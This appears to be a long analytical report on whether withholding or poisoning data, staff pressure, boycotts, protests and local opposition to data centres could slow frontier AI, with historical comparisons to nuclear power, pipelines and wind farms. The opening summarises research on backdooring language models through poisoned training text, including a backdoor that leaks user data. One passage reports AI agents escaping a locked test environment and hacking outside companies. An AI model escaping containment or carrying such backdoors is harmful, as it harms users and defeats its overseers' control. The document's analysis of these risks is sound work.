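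Without the phrase, the models wrote normally, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred web pages could ruin a frontier model. In a related test, the researchers planted a different backdoor during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and found no substantial loss on standard tests of ability. A backdoor can work with so little text because the model only has to learn one narrow association that nothing else in the data contradicts. To make the model worse at mathematics or programming, an attacker would probably have to outweigh a large share of the good examples.

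The experiment didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the full process that turns a trained model into a product. In one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because a developer can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method.

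Poisoning could still cause some delay. A developer might find a backdoor just before release and have to retrain part of the model, or assign more staff to checking data. The experiment measured neither effect, and no frontier developer is known to have postponed a model because of poisoning.

Spoiling training data could harm users even if it didn't slow development. Anthropic gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model leak sensitive data. If the developer missed it, the model would be released on schedule and could leak its users' files. Planted medical falsehoods could likewise harm patients who had never heard of the campaign. Someone who spoiled data because they thought AI was unsafe would be making it more dangerous. Withholding data is much less harmful, but it can also make models less safe. Fan's restricted models knew less medicine and were easier to mislead.

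### How far the results apply to frontier developers

If a frontier developer obeyed every block and could not replace the 8 percent of text that Fan and colleagues removed, it would run out of text about five weeks earlier. If it lost one-third of its supply, it would run out about six months earlier. These figures are based on Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year and on a common rule of thumb, used by Souly and colleagues, that a model needs about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Under this rule, the text needed for a training run grows with the square root of its compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. The developer could stay on schedule until its text ran out, and would then need another kind of training material, as it eventually would have without the blocks.

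Developers already have several ways around withheld or spoiled data. They buy licences, collect data from their own users, and generate synthetic data, which is training material written by AI models. Synthetic data from an older model can carry some of what that model learned from pages that are now blocked. Developers also filter out poor or duplicate pages, so some of the text that people withhold or spoil would never have reached a model.

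Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, further reduces the dependence on web pages. A model that learns programming this way needs problems and a reliable way to check its answers, and a newspaper can't withhold those with robots.txt. The experiments on strikes, blocking and poisoning didn't test this kind of training, so they provide little evidence of how fast models improve through it.

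Vincent expects developers' use of licensed, synthetic and private data to shift people's leverage towards scarce data. In a specialised field, perhaps only ten people can write a hard problem or judge whether a model has solved it. If all ten refused, they could hold back the model in that field. But a developer can raise its offer until one of them accepts, and its model can keep improving at everything else in the meantime.

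## Pressure from workers, customers, investors and protesters

A developer that can't hire one outside specialist can usually find another. It would have more trouble if a large part of its own staff refused to work, since nobody else knows its systems as well. Customers and investors can withhold money. Protesters don't supply anything the developer needs, so they can only obstruct its work or turn the public against it.

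### What staff can withhold

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how strong staff pressure can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He was back within five days of his dismissal. The threat worked because almost everyone joined in and Microsoft was ready to hire them. But the employees were not trying to slow AI down, and many stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

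The effect is much harder to see when only a few people leave. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI launched GPT-4o that week and its first reasoning model, o1, four months later.

Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers quit and it takes six months to replace them. The laboratory loses 25 researcher-years, or 2.5 percent of a year's work, which is about nine days of work by the whole staff. It would lose more if the 50 knew things that nobody else did, and less if its research was limited by compute rather than people.

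Staff can also refuse a particular kind of work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let it use the company's AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the signers urged their own employers to resist the same pressure. OpenAI soon made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. The signers' demands would have restricted how the military used AI models, but would not have delayed the development of new ones.

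In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July 2026, AI workers asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary; they didn't ask for an immediate one.

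The letter put little pressure on the companies, because some of their leaders agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. In a supportive statement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI. The signers were asking for a rule change, and they kept working in the meantime.

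OpenAI did pause model training that summer, but Altman said a security breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Worried employees may have made the decision easier, but there is no public evidence that a letter or a resignation has ever changed a frontier model's release date.

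### Whether only the cautious leave

Persuading researchers to quit could also backfire. The researchers who worry most about safety are the most likely to leave, so their former employer would become less careful, or a rival that cares less would finish first. Readers raised this objection when lc proposed such persuasion in 2022. lc replied that good intentions matter little if a researcher's daily work speeds AI up, and doubted that the worried researchers were restraining their colleagues much. But lc didn't want people working on safety to leave, and thought that anyone who became worried but stayed could still push the company towards safer work.

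The effect of a resignation probably depends on the person's job. When a safety researcher resigns, as Leike did, the company loses a check on its work and hardly slows down. An engineer who makes training runs more efficient slows the company by leaving, at least until it finds a replacement. Workers who stay can still speak publicly, and the signers of the July letter got attention largely because they still worked at the companies.

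### Customers and shareholders

ChatGPT's standard subscription costs $20 a month in the United States. If a million subscribers cancelled for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million, or about 1.2 percent of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. It would also need less computing power. Free users have even less leverage, because each question they ask costs the company money.

QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's political ties, and it grew after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Many who left switched to Anthropic's Claude, which briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast at the time, but the boycott can explain little of this because the company earns most of its money from businesses. Switching to Claude also only moves revenue from one frontier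 developer to another. To slow the industry as a whole, customers would have to use less AI, and businesses that have built it into their work have little reason to do that.

Investors can sell their shares, but because other investors buy them, the company suffers only if the share price falls far enough to make new capital more expensive. One of lc's readers suggested an ethical index fund that left out companies trying to build AGI, such as Meta and Google. Savers would see the fund in their pension menus, and unsafe development would cost the companies money. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much ethical divestment raises companies' cost of capital and found the effect too small to change what companies build. They advised ethical investors to keep their shares and vote instead.

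Voting is not much more promising at the largest AI companies. Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually advisory, and special classes of shares give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta and Google's two founders a majority at Alphabet. In 2025, shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rejected proposals for more reporting on AI, for example on the data it uses. A 2024 proposal at Apple for a report on how the company used AI did unusually well, with 37.5 percent of the vote. All of these proposals were only for reporting, so passing them would not have delayed a training run.

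Lenders have more influence, at least over companies like Oracle and CoreWeave that borrow to build data centers. But a safer model matters to lenders only if it makes repayment more likely.

### Blockades, hunger strikes and public sympathy

StopAI, a small American group that wants a permanent ban on AGI, blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested some of the group's members. In September 2025 one protester began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office. The London protesters wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies stopped too. The strikes ended within about a month without a promise from either company.

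Blocking the door of an AI company's office inconveniences the staff but doesn't interrupt training, because the chips are in data centres that may be a thousand miles away and the staff can work from home for a day. Protesters therefore have to rely on public sympathy, and experiments suggest that disruption can both gain and lose it.

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) showed people accounts of different protests. Extreme actions, such as blocking a road or damaging property, lowered support for the movement. People thought these actions were immoral and identified less with the protesters. This is a dilemma for activists because the same actions tend to attract the most attention.

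In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group whose tactics and demands the researchers varied. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. Next to the radicals, the moderates seemed more reasonable, and participants identified with them more.

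Some evidence of this effect comes from outside online experiments. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

The online experiments don't establish that AI protesters should be more disruptive. Participants gave their opinions right after reading short descriptions, so the results may not hold over months of news coverage. Participants also knew which group had done what, whereas most people could not name two AI protest groups and might blame everyone who worries about AI for what one group did. A moderate group can also become more popular without getting a law passed or delaying a model.

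Violence is wrong because it hurts and terrifies people, whatever its effect on public opinion. It would also give companies and governments a reason to treat peaceful critics as a security threat. Any benefit to moderates depends on the public seeing them as separate from the violent group, and the public may stop doing so if moderates make excuses for the violence.

### What people say about data centres

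Unlike AI protesters, opponents of data centres already have most of the public on their side, though only recently. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), 65 percent of American voters supported building data centres across the country in March 2025 and 14 percent opposed it. By April 2026, about 36 percent supported it and 53 percent opposed it. Opposition that month was 55 percent when the question mentioned AI and 51 percent when it mentioned only storing and processing data, so most opponents would apparently object to data centres whatever they were for.

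Local opposition grew just as fast. Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* describes an August 2026 poll for Heatmap in which 75 percent opposed an AI data centre in their area, up from 42 percent a year earlier. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that only 4 percent strongly supported one.

Some of the change may come from people learning what data centres are. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about them rose from 25 to 35 percent between January and the summer of 2026. The share who thought they harmed the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (2026).

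In a June poll by the firm Milltown, slightly more people said they would support a data centre near their home than oppose it, though 49 percent wanted a temporary pause in construction and only 16 percent opposed a pause. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) adds that just 8 percent of the opponents of a nearby data centre knew of one near them. But Reuters (2026) found that month that 77 percent of Americans worried that AI would make electricity more expensive.

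Some opponents of AI data centres want limits rather than a ban. In a New York Times and Siena University poll, 56 percent favoured limits and 38 percent favoured a complete ban on building more, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). The table compares these surveys with two larger or more detailed ones, from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) and PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

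| Pollster | Sample | Time in 2026 | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milltown | Not given | Published in June | One near your home | 34% oppose, 38% support |
| Ipsos for Reuters | 4,531 people | June | One in your community | 57% oppose |
| Annenberg | 1,320 adult citizens | June–July | One near your home | 61% oppose |
| Pew | 10,548 adults | July–August | A new one in your area | 60% uncomfortable |
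| Embold for Heatmap | 2,045 registered voters | August | One in your area | 75% oppose |
| New York Times and Siena | 1,503 likely voters | September | Building AI data centres in the US | 61% oppose, 34% support |
| AP Voter Poll | About 80,000 voters | November | A new one in your community | About 75% oppose |

The samples and wording differ too much for the table to show a trend. How near the data centres are can by itself change the answer a lot. When Stockton University polled the same New Jersey voters about three locations, 40 percent opposed data centres in the country as a whole, 52 percent in the state and 65 percent in their own town (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

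### What people say about slowing AI

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to NORC's summary of the poll (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

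They might still oppose a slowdown on some terms. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely and many wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). These views are compatible if both countries slow down together, but an American who holds both might well oppose a campaign that delayed only American companies.

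Opposition to data centres has also grown without a matching change in opinion about AI. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years stayed at 39 percent and the share saying the government regulates AI too little stayed at 68 percent. If local campaigns were turning people against AI in general, at least one of these two shares would probably have risen.

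### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, by Lundry's count, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives 40 out of 41, because trackers disagree about which measures to include. Ohio had the most measures, and 11 of its municipalities passed bans, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

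The restricting side typically won about 77 percent of the vote, but it did better when people could picture what they were voting against. In Lundry's analysis, it averaged 79 percent in votes on specific projects but only 51 percent in votes on procedural rules that didn't mention data centres. Its one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, was over a procedural rule. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, offers another explanation for that defeat. A data centre was already under way in Harwood, and local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cost the town revenue.

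These votes may have little effect on frontier developers. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that it is unclear whether the votes will affect projects already under way, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Many of the new bans apply only above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts, so a developer could still build some of these sites.

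In the Associated Press' election survey, about three-quarters of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, with majorities in both Republican and Democratic states, according to its *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. But only about a quarter called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress. Many more said that government corruption or the cost of living was highly important.

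Other pollsters got very different answers about how much the issue mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters what had driven their vote, AI came last with 1 percent. Lundry describes an experiment that helps to explain the difference. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether these positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said that data centres had influenced them. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but TrueDot chose the halves at random, so the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the wording.

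It is also uncertain how much data centres helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. In the August survey in Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjustment for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already disliked the Republicans may have turned against data centres because President Trump defended them. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that Democratic support rose from 54 to 61 percent between May and October among people living within about a mile of a data centre, and from 53 to 55 percent nationally. But the sample may have been small, because few people live that close. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data centre and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

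### Whether opposition to buildings leads to rules on AI

The best political argument for friction is that it could build a coalition strong enough to change the rules. Farmers, environmentalists and people with high electricity bills are already organised against data centres. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups working together over water and farmland. If people who fear advanced AI helped these groups now, the groups might help them in return when a law on AI comes up for a vote.

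Politicians have noticed this pressure. A Republican campaign memo quoted by Truthout warned that if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". Husted lost. By Data Center Watch's count, 32 of the 34 candidates who had won governorships by the time of an Associated Press story supported tighter regulation of data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The push for a national data-centre moratorium was already becoming mainstream among House Democrats in July, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*.

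Elections can also replace the officials who run the procedures that developers depend on. Associated Press' *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the state's utility commission in 2025, after a campaign about electricity bills. Such commissioners help decide who pays for the new power plants that data centres need.

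But the winners have mostly promised rules about data center buildings. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, came to support a moratorium during the campaign. He told the Associated Press he was discussing disclosure of water and energy use, community consent and protection for electricity customers. A developer could meet all of these requirements and still train any model it wanted. OpenAI responded to the election by publishing new commitments to the towns where it builds and asking lawmakers for clear rules.

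One supporter of an alliance proposed that a county's data-centre ban include a clause forbidding companies to release untested models there. The supporter expected the state to challenge the clause, since counties don't normally regulate software, but thought the dispute would at least make people ask what an untested model is. A critic thought the two causes were too different for this to work, because a local ban may only move the data centre, perhaps to somewhere with weaker laws. The Associated Press reports that Morgan Stanley expects the country to split between places that welcome data centres and places that don't.

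#### The risk of belonging to one party

Data centres are unpopular in both parties, but the politicians who campaigned against them in 2026 were mostly Democrats. Democrats and their allies spent more than three times as much as Republicans on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. If AI safety becomes part of the same Democratic cause, Republicans may reject it for that reason alone, and Trump can stall federal legislation. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats already thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

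The issue isn't identified with one party yet. Likely voters in the New York Times and Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on data centres, by 42 to 40 percent. Crowley, a Democrat, took a harder line because his Republican opponent was attacking him over it. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa despite his late pause, which she called a pause "in name only", according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other Republicans could conclude from his defeat that they should oppose data centres earlier, or that what they do makes no difference.

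Some of the Democrats' own supporters also benefit from data centres. Labour unions have generally been more favourable because construction provides steady, well-paid work.

#### Environmental claims

A coalition that relies on weak arguments may lose support when people hear better ones. The Rainey Center, a policy group that wants to make building easier, told voters that modern data centres recycle their water and can reuse it for up to a decade. Net support for data centres rose by 31 points. If opponents mainly fear for their water, developers could win many of them over with better cooling and an advertising campaign. People who had repeated exaggerated claims about water to slow AI might then lose credibility on AI too.

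The Rainey Center's test probably overstates how easily this would happen. Respondents heard only one side and answered immediately, whereas opponents would reply in a real campaign. According to the campaign group Data Center Resistance, cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the November measures. The figure comes from one side, but even a much smaller advantage should have been enough to spread a persuasive fact about cooling, and the companies still lost nearly everywhere. Electricity bills were also a bigger worry than water in TrueDot's survey, by 23 to 13 percent, and recycling water does not lower them.

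#### Goodwill inside the companies

People who want rules on AI need experts to explain why the rules are necessary, and many of the best-known experts work for AI companies. One of lc's readers compared this with trying to limit fossil fuels when the only recognised climate experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives, and thought it would be foolish to antagonise them. The reader had used this argument for years against calling for bans, but dropped it after deciding that AGI might arrive around 2030 instead of 2040, which left too little time to win the industry over.

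Another reader worried that governments may be less willing to trust people who have spent years organising protests. This matters in a crisis, when ministers turn to experts they already trust.

The 1,324 signers of the July letter are the kind of people these readers had in mind. A county's refusal to rezone land is unlikely to change their minds about AI, and many may not hear of it. A campaign that treats them as enemies, or urges their colleagues to quit, is more likely to lose their support. Planning disputes are therefore politically safer than pressure on staff, provided campaigners don't make claims about water or electricity that the engineers know are false.

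## What happened when other technologies were obstructed

Large-scale opposition to data centres began too recently to show what a decade of it would do. Opponents of nuclear power, oil pipelines, wind farms and genetically modified crops have had much longer, and some won. But the technologies they fought often had other problems, such as weak demand or bad management, so it is hard to tell how much the opponents achieved.

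### Nuclear power and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

American utilities ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, then cancelled more than a hundred of them. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay, won an important case against the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors. A federal appeals court held on 23 July that the AEC's rules violated the National Environmental Policy Act, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Comm., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1971). The Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC independently assessed only the dangers of radiation and not, for example, the hot water that a plant releases into a river.

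Every reactor needed an AEC licence, so the ruling affected 97 reactors by Resources for the Future's count, with a combined capacity of 87 gigawatts. About a third were already under construction. Utilities now had to prepare a full environmental impact statement for each plant. Davis (2018), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, drew on papers from the AEC and engineering firms and found that the requirement added about two years to an expected six, mostly before construction could start.

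The opponents had sued under an existing law, so their lawsuit was friction, though it led the AEC to write new regulations. The AEC let construction continue at Calvert Cliffs, the plant they had sued over, because so much money had already been spent on it, and both reactors were running by 1977.

The ruling was one of several reasons for delay. In its report for 1971, the AEC also blamed late components, a shortage of skilled workers, inflation and safety requirements that changed after engineers had finished a design. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes an AEC report from March 1968 that showed costs rising, partly for reasons that also affected other kinds of power plant.

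### How interest turns delay into cost

A utility borrows to build a reactor and owes interest for years before it can sell any electricity. Engineers often leave this out and quote the overnight cost, meaning what the plant would cost if workers could build it in a single night. Suppose a utility spends an overnight cost C in equal instalments at the end of each of n years and pays interest at a rate r. On opening day it owes:

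(C / n) × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r

The table applies this to a plant with an overnight cost of $3 billion and an interest rate of 10 percent.

| Schedule | Owed at opening | Interest included |
|---|---|---|
| Six years of construction | $3.86 billion | $0.86 billion |
| Two years' wait, then six years of construction | $3.86 billion | $0.86 billion |
| Six years of construction, then two years idle | $4.67 billion | $1.67 billion |
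| The same spending spread over twelve years | $5.35 billion | $2.35 billion |

A two-year delay before construction adds no interest in this example, although inflation may raise the price and the utility still has to pay its planners. The same delay after the plant is finished costs more than $800 million. Doubling the construction time nearly triples the interest, even if the plant needs no extra concrete or labour. At an interest rate of 15 percent, roughly what some utilities paid to borrow in the early 1980s, the plant that takes twelve years to build would cost $7.25 billion.

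Delays of this length were common. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Interest also raised costs in countries that built faster. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) puts the overnight cost of France's reactors at €83 billion, to which the national utility's figures add €23 billion of interest.

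### The plant that never opened

Opponents stopped a nuclear reactor on Long Island after its owner had finished building it. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) first expected its Shoreham plant to cost $65 million. The final cost was nearly $5.5 billion, according to the Long Island Power Authority. News 12 reports that LILCO originally planned to finish the plant in 1977, but that year it postponed the opening to 1980 and the estimated cost passed $1 billion. The project was therefore already late and over budget before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979.

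After the Three Mile Island accident, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County, New York, where the Shoreham nuclear plant was being built, concluded in 1983 that it couldn't evacuate people safely, and both the county and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to take part in planning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* gives this as the main reason Shoreham never operated. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, finished it in 1984 and waited almost five years for a full licence. At 10 percent interest, each year of waiting on a $5 billion plant costs $500 million.

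LILCO also had problems that its opponents didn't cause. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* describes faults in the emergency diesel generators. In 1985 a hurricane cut off electricity in parts of eastern Long Island for up to two weeks, and LILCO was slow to restore it. Richard Kessel, who later chaired the state authority that took over the plant, told Long Island Press that this was "the final dagger", on top of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

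A political deal closed Shoreham. New York had created a public authority that could take over the plant, and in 1988 LILCO tentatively agreed to give the plant up. In return, the company expected a large tax write-off, an agreement on electricity prices and cheaper refinancing for $2 billion of its debt, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The state would build other kinds of power plant to replace the lost supply. Under the final agreement in 1989, a state agency took the reactor for a dollar. Regulators still granted the operating licence six weeks later, so LILCO could probably have opened the plant without the deal. LILCO put the cost of closing and dismantling the plant, including property costs, at $965 million, according to the New York State Comptroller.

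The same tactic failed at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Massachusetts, which had towns inside the evacuation zone, refused to help plan for an emergency. Federal regulators changed their rules to let the utility submit its own plan, and Seabrook opened in 1990, fourteen years after construction began. The delay still did great damage, as the plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988 and only one of the two planned reactors was finished. A government that wants a project can remove a local veto, but it may act too late to save the company building it.

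### Why American reactors became so expensive

Researchers disagree about how much regulation contributed to the rise in costs. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, two of whom worked at the institute. The study compared the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the United States was an outlier. Costs rose less in most other countries and fell in South Korea, where a single utility ran the whole programme. The study concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive. Pielke reports that, in the study's data, American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident cost 2.8 times as much as those finished earlier and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight costs exclude interest, so the increase came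 from extra work and higher prices.

Koomey and colleagues reject much of this. They argue that overnight costs hide one of the main effects of slow construction, and that nobody has independently audited the South Korean figures. In almost every other country in the study, costs rose from the 1970s onwards. They accept that the accident made American reactors more expensive, but note that 40 percent of the cancellations came before it. The Cato Institute likewise finds that costs rose by 190 percent among reactors started after 1967 and finished before the accident.

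*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72 percent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. New safety rules contributed to these costs, but so did poor organisation. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools or because crews got in each other's way. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell five to six times faster than in construction as a whole.

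The researchers separated the causes in more detail for the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and other safety staff disrupting work on site. Design changes accounted for roughly another 30 percent, and most of the rest came from declining on-site performance that no safety rule had directly required. The containment building made up only 3–4 percent of a plant's total cost in the 1970s and 1980s, so these shares may not apply to the whole plant.

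None of these studies estimates how much of the increase opponents caused. Protests and lawsuits probably contributed to some of the new safety rules, but regulators would have introduced others after Three Mile Island even if nobody had protested.

Opponents of nuclear power also benefited from slower growth in electricity demand. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, but after the oil shock of 1973 it grew by only 2 or 3 percent. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1972 to open in 1980 might have expected demand to rise by 72 percent by then. At 2.5 percent a year, demand would have risen by only 22 percent. Such a utility had little reason to fight for an early opening date and might have welcomed an excuse to cancel.

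For about thirty years after Three Mile Island, no American utility started building a new reactor. Formal rules helped prolong the halt. In 1976, for example, California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The country got its electricity from other sources, mainly coal at first. Opponents helped to stop nuclear construction in the United States, but France, Japan and South Korea kept building reactors.

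### Two oil pipelines

Keystone XL would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Alberta to Nebraska. Its developer, TransCanada, applied in 2008 for the presidential permit it needed to cross the border. Landowners contested the route through Nebraska, and environmental groups campaigned against the permit because they wanted to keep the oil in the ground. President Obama refused the permit in 2015. President Trump granted it in 2017, but a federal judge halted the project the next year over flaws in the environmental review. These delays left the pipeline unfinished when President Biden, who opposed it, took office in January 2021. He revoked the permit that month, and the company abandoned the project in June, almost thirteen years after applying.

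Much of the oil reached the United States anyway, through other pipelines and by rail. American imports of Canadian crude roughly doubled between 2008 and 2022. In 2014 TransCanada opened the southern section of Keystone XL, from Oklahoma to Texas, which needed no presidential permit because it didn't cross a border. Obstruction of the pipeline and others like it did hold back production for a time. In 2019 Alberta's government ordered oil companies to cut output because they couldn't ship it all. But oil prices had collapsed in 2014, which made a new pipeline less urgent.

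The Dakota Access pipeline, from North Dakota to Illinois, opened only about five months late. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe feared that a leak would pollute the Missouri River, its water supply, and thousands of protesters camped nearby in 2016. That December the Army refused to let the pipeline cross under a reservoir on the river, but by then the developer, Energy Transfer, had built most of the rest. Trump took office the next month and told the Army to reconsider, and the pipeline opened in June 2017. Until then, producers sent their oil by rail. In 2020 a judge ordered Energy Transfer to empty the pipeline during a fuller environmental review, but an appeals court let the pipeline keep running.

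Biden stopped Keystone XL but let Dakota Access continue operating. Keystone XL was mostly unbuilt, whereas closing Dakota Access would have taken away a route oil companies already used. In 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay Energy Transfer more than $660 million over the Dakota Access protests, though a judge later cut the amount by about half.

### Wind farms

Wind farms resemble data centres more closely than reactors or pipelines do, because developers of both can choose among many sites and often need a county's approval. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,184 projects in the United States and 231 in Canada between 2000 and 2016, using almost 36,000 news articles to find protests, lawsuits, attempts to pass restrictive laws and hostile letters to the editor. Opponents contested 17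 percent of the American projects and 18 percent of the Canadian ones.

Opposition to wind projects became more common over time, affecting 13 percent of projects in the United States in 2000–2008 and 19 percent in 2009–2016. By 2016 it affected almost one project in four, Stokes said in a post quoted in Heatmap's *It's Too Easy to Block a Wind Farm in America*. Where American news articles gave the number of protesters, the median was 23. The most common tactic in the United States was going to court, which opponents did in 68 percent of the disputes.

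The study does not measure how long the projects were delayed. It also mostly covers projects that were close to completion, so it misses many that failed early. The researchers found another 25 contested projects in a separate list from Columbia University, and developers had cancelled all but one. The cancelled projects averaged almost 200 megawatts, compared with 70 for American projects that met no opposition.

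Even so, wind power grew from less than 1 percent of American electricity in 2000 to 8 percent in 2020. Opponents contested 31 percent of projects in the Northeast, but developers built most of their turbines in the states from Minnesota to Texas. Opposition was probably only one reason they built there, since these states also have strong winds and plenty of open land.

Opponents did more damage when a developer was committed to a single place. Cape Wind proposed 130 turbines off the coast of Massachusetts in 2001, and wealthy residents helped fund years of lawsuits against it. The project had its main federal approvals by 2011 but missed a financing deadline at the end of 2014. Two utilities then cancelled their contracts to buy its electricity, and the developer gave up in 2017, although nobody had banned the project. Another company later built Vineyard Wind farther out to sea. It first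 supplied electricity in 2024, so offshore wind in the area was delayed by more than a decade.

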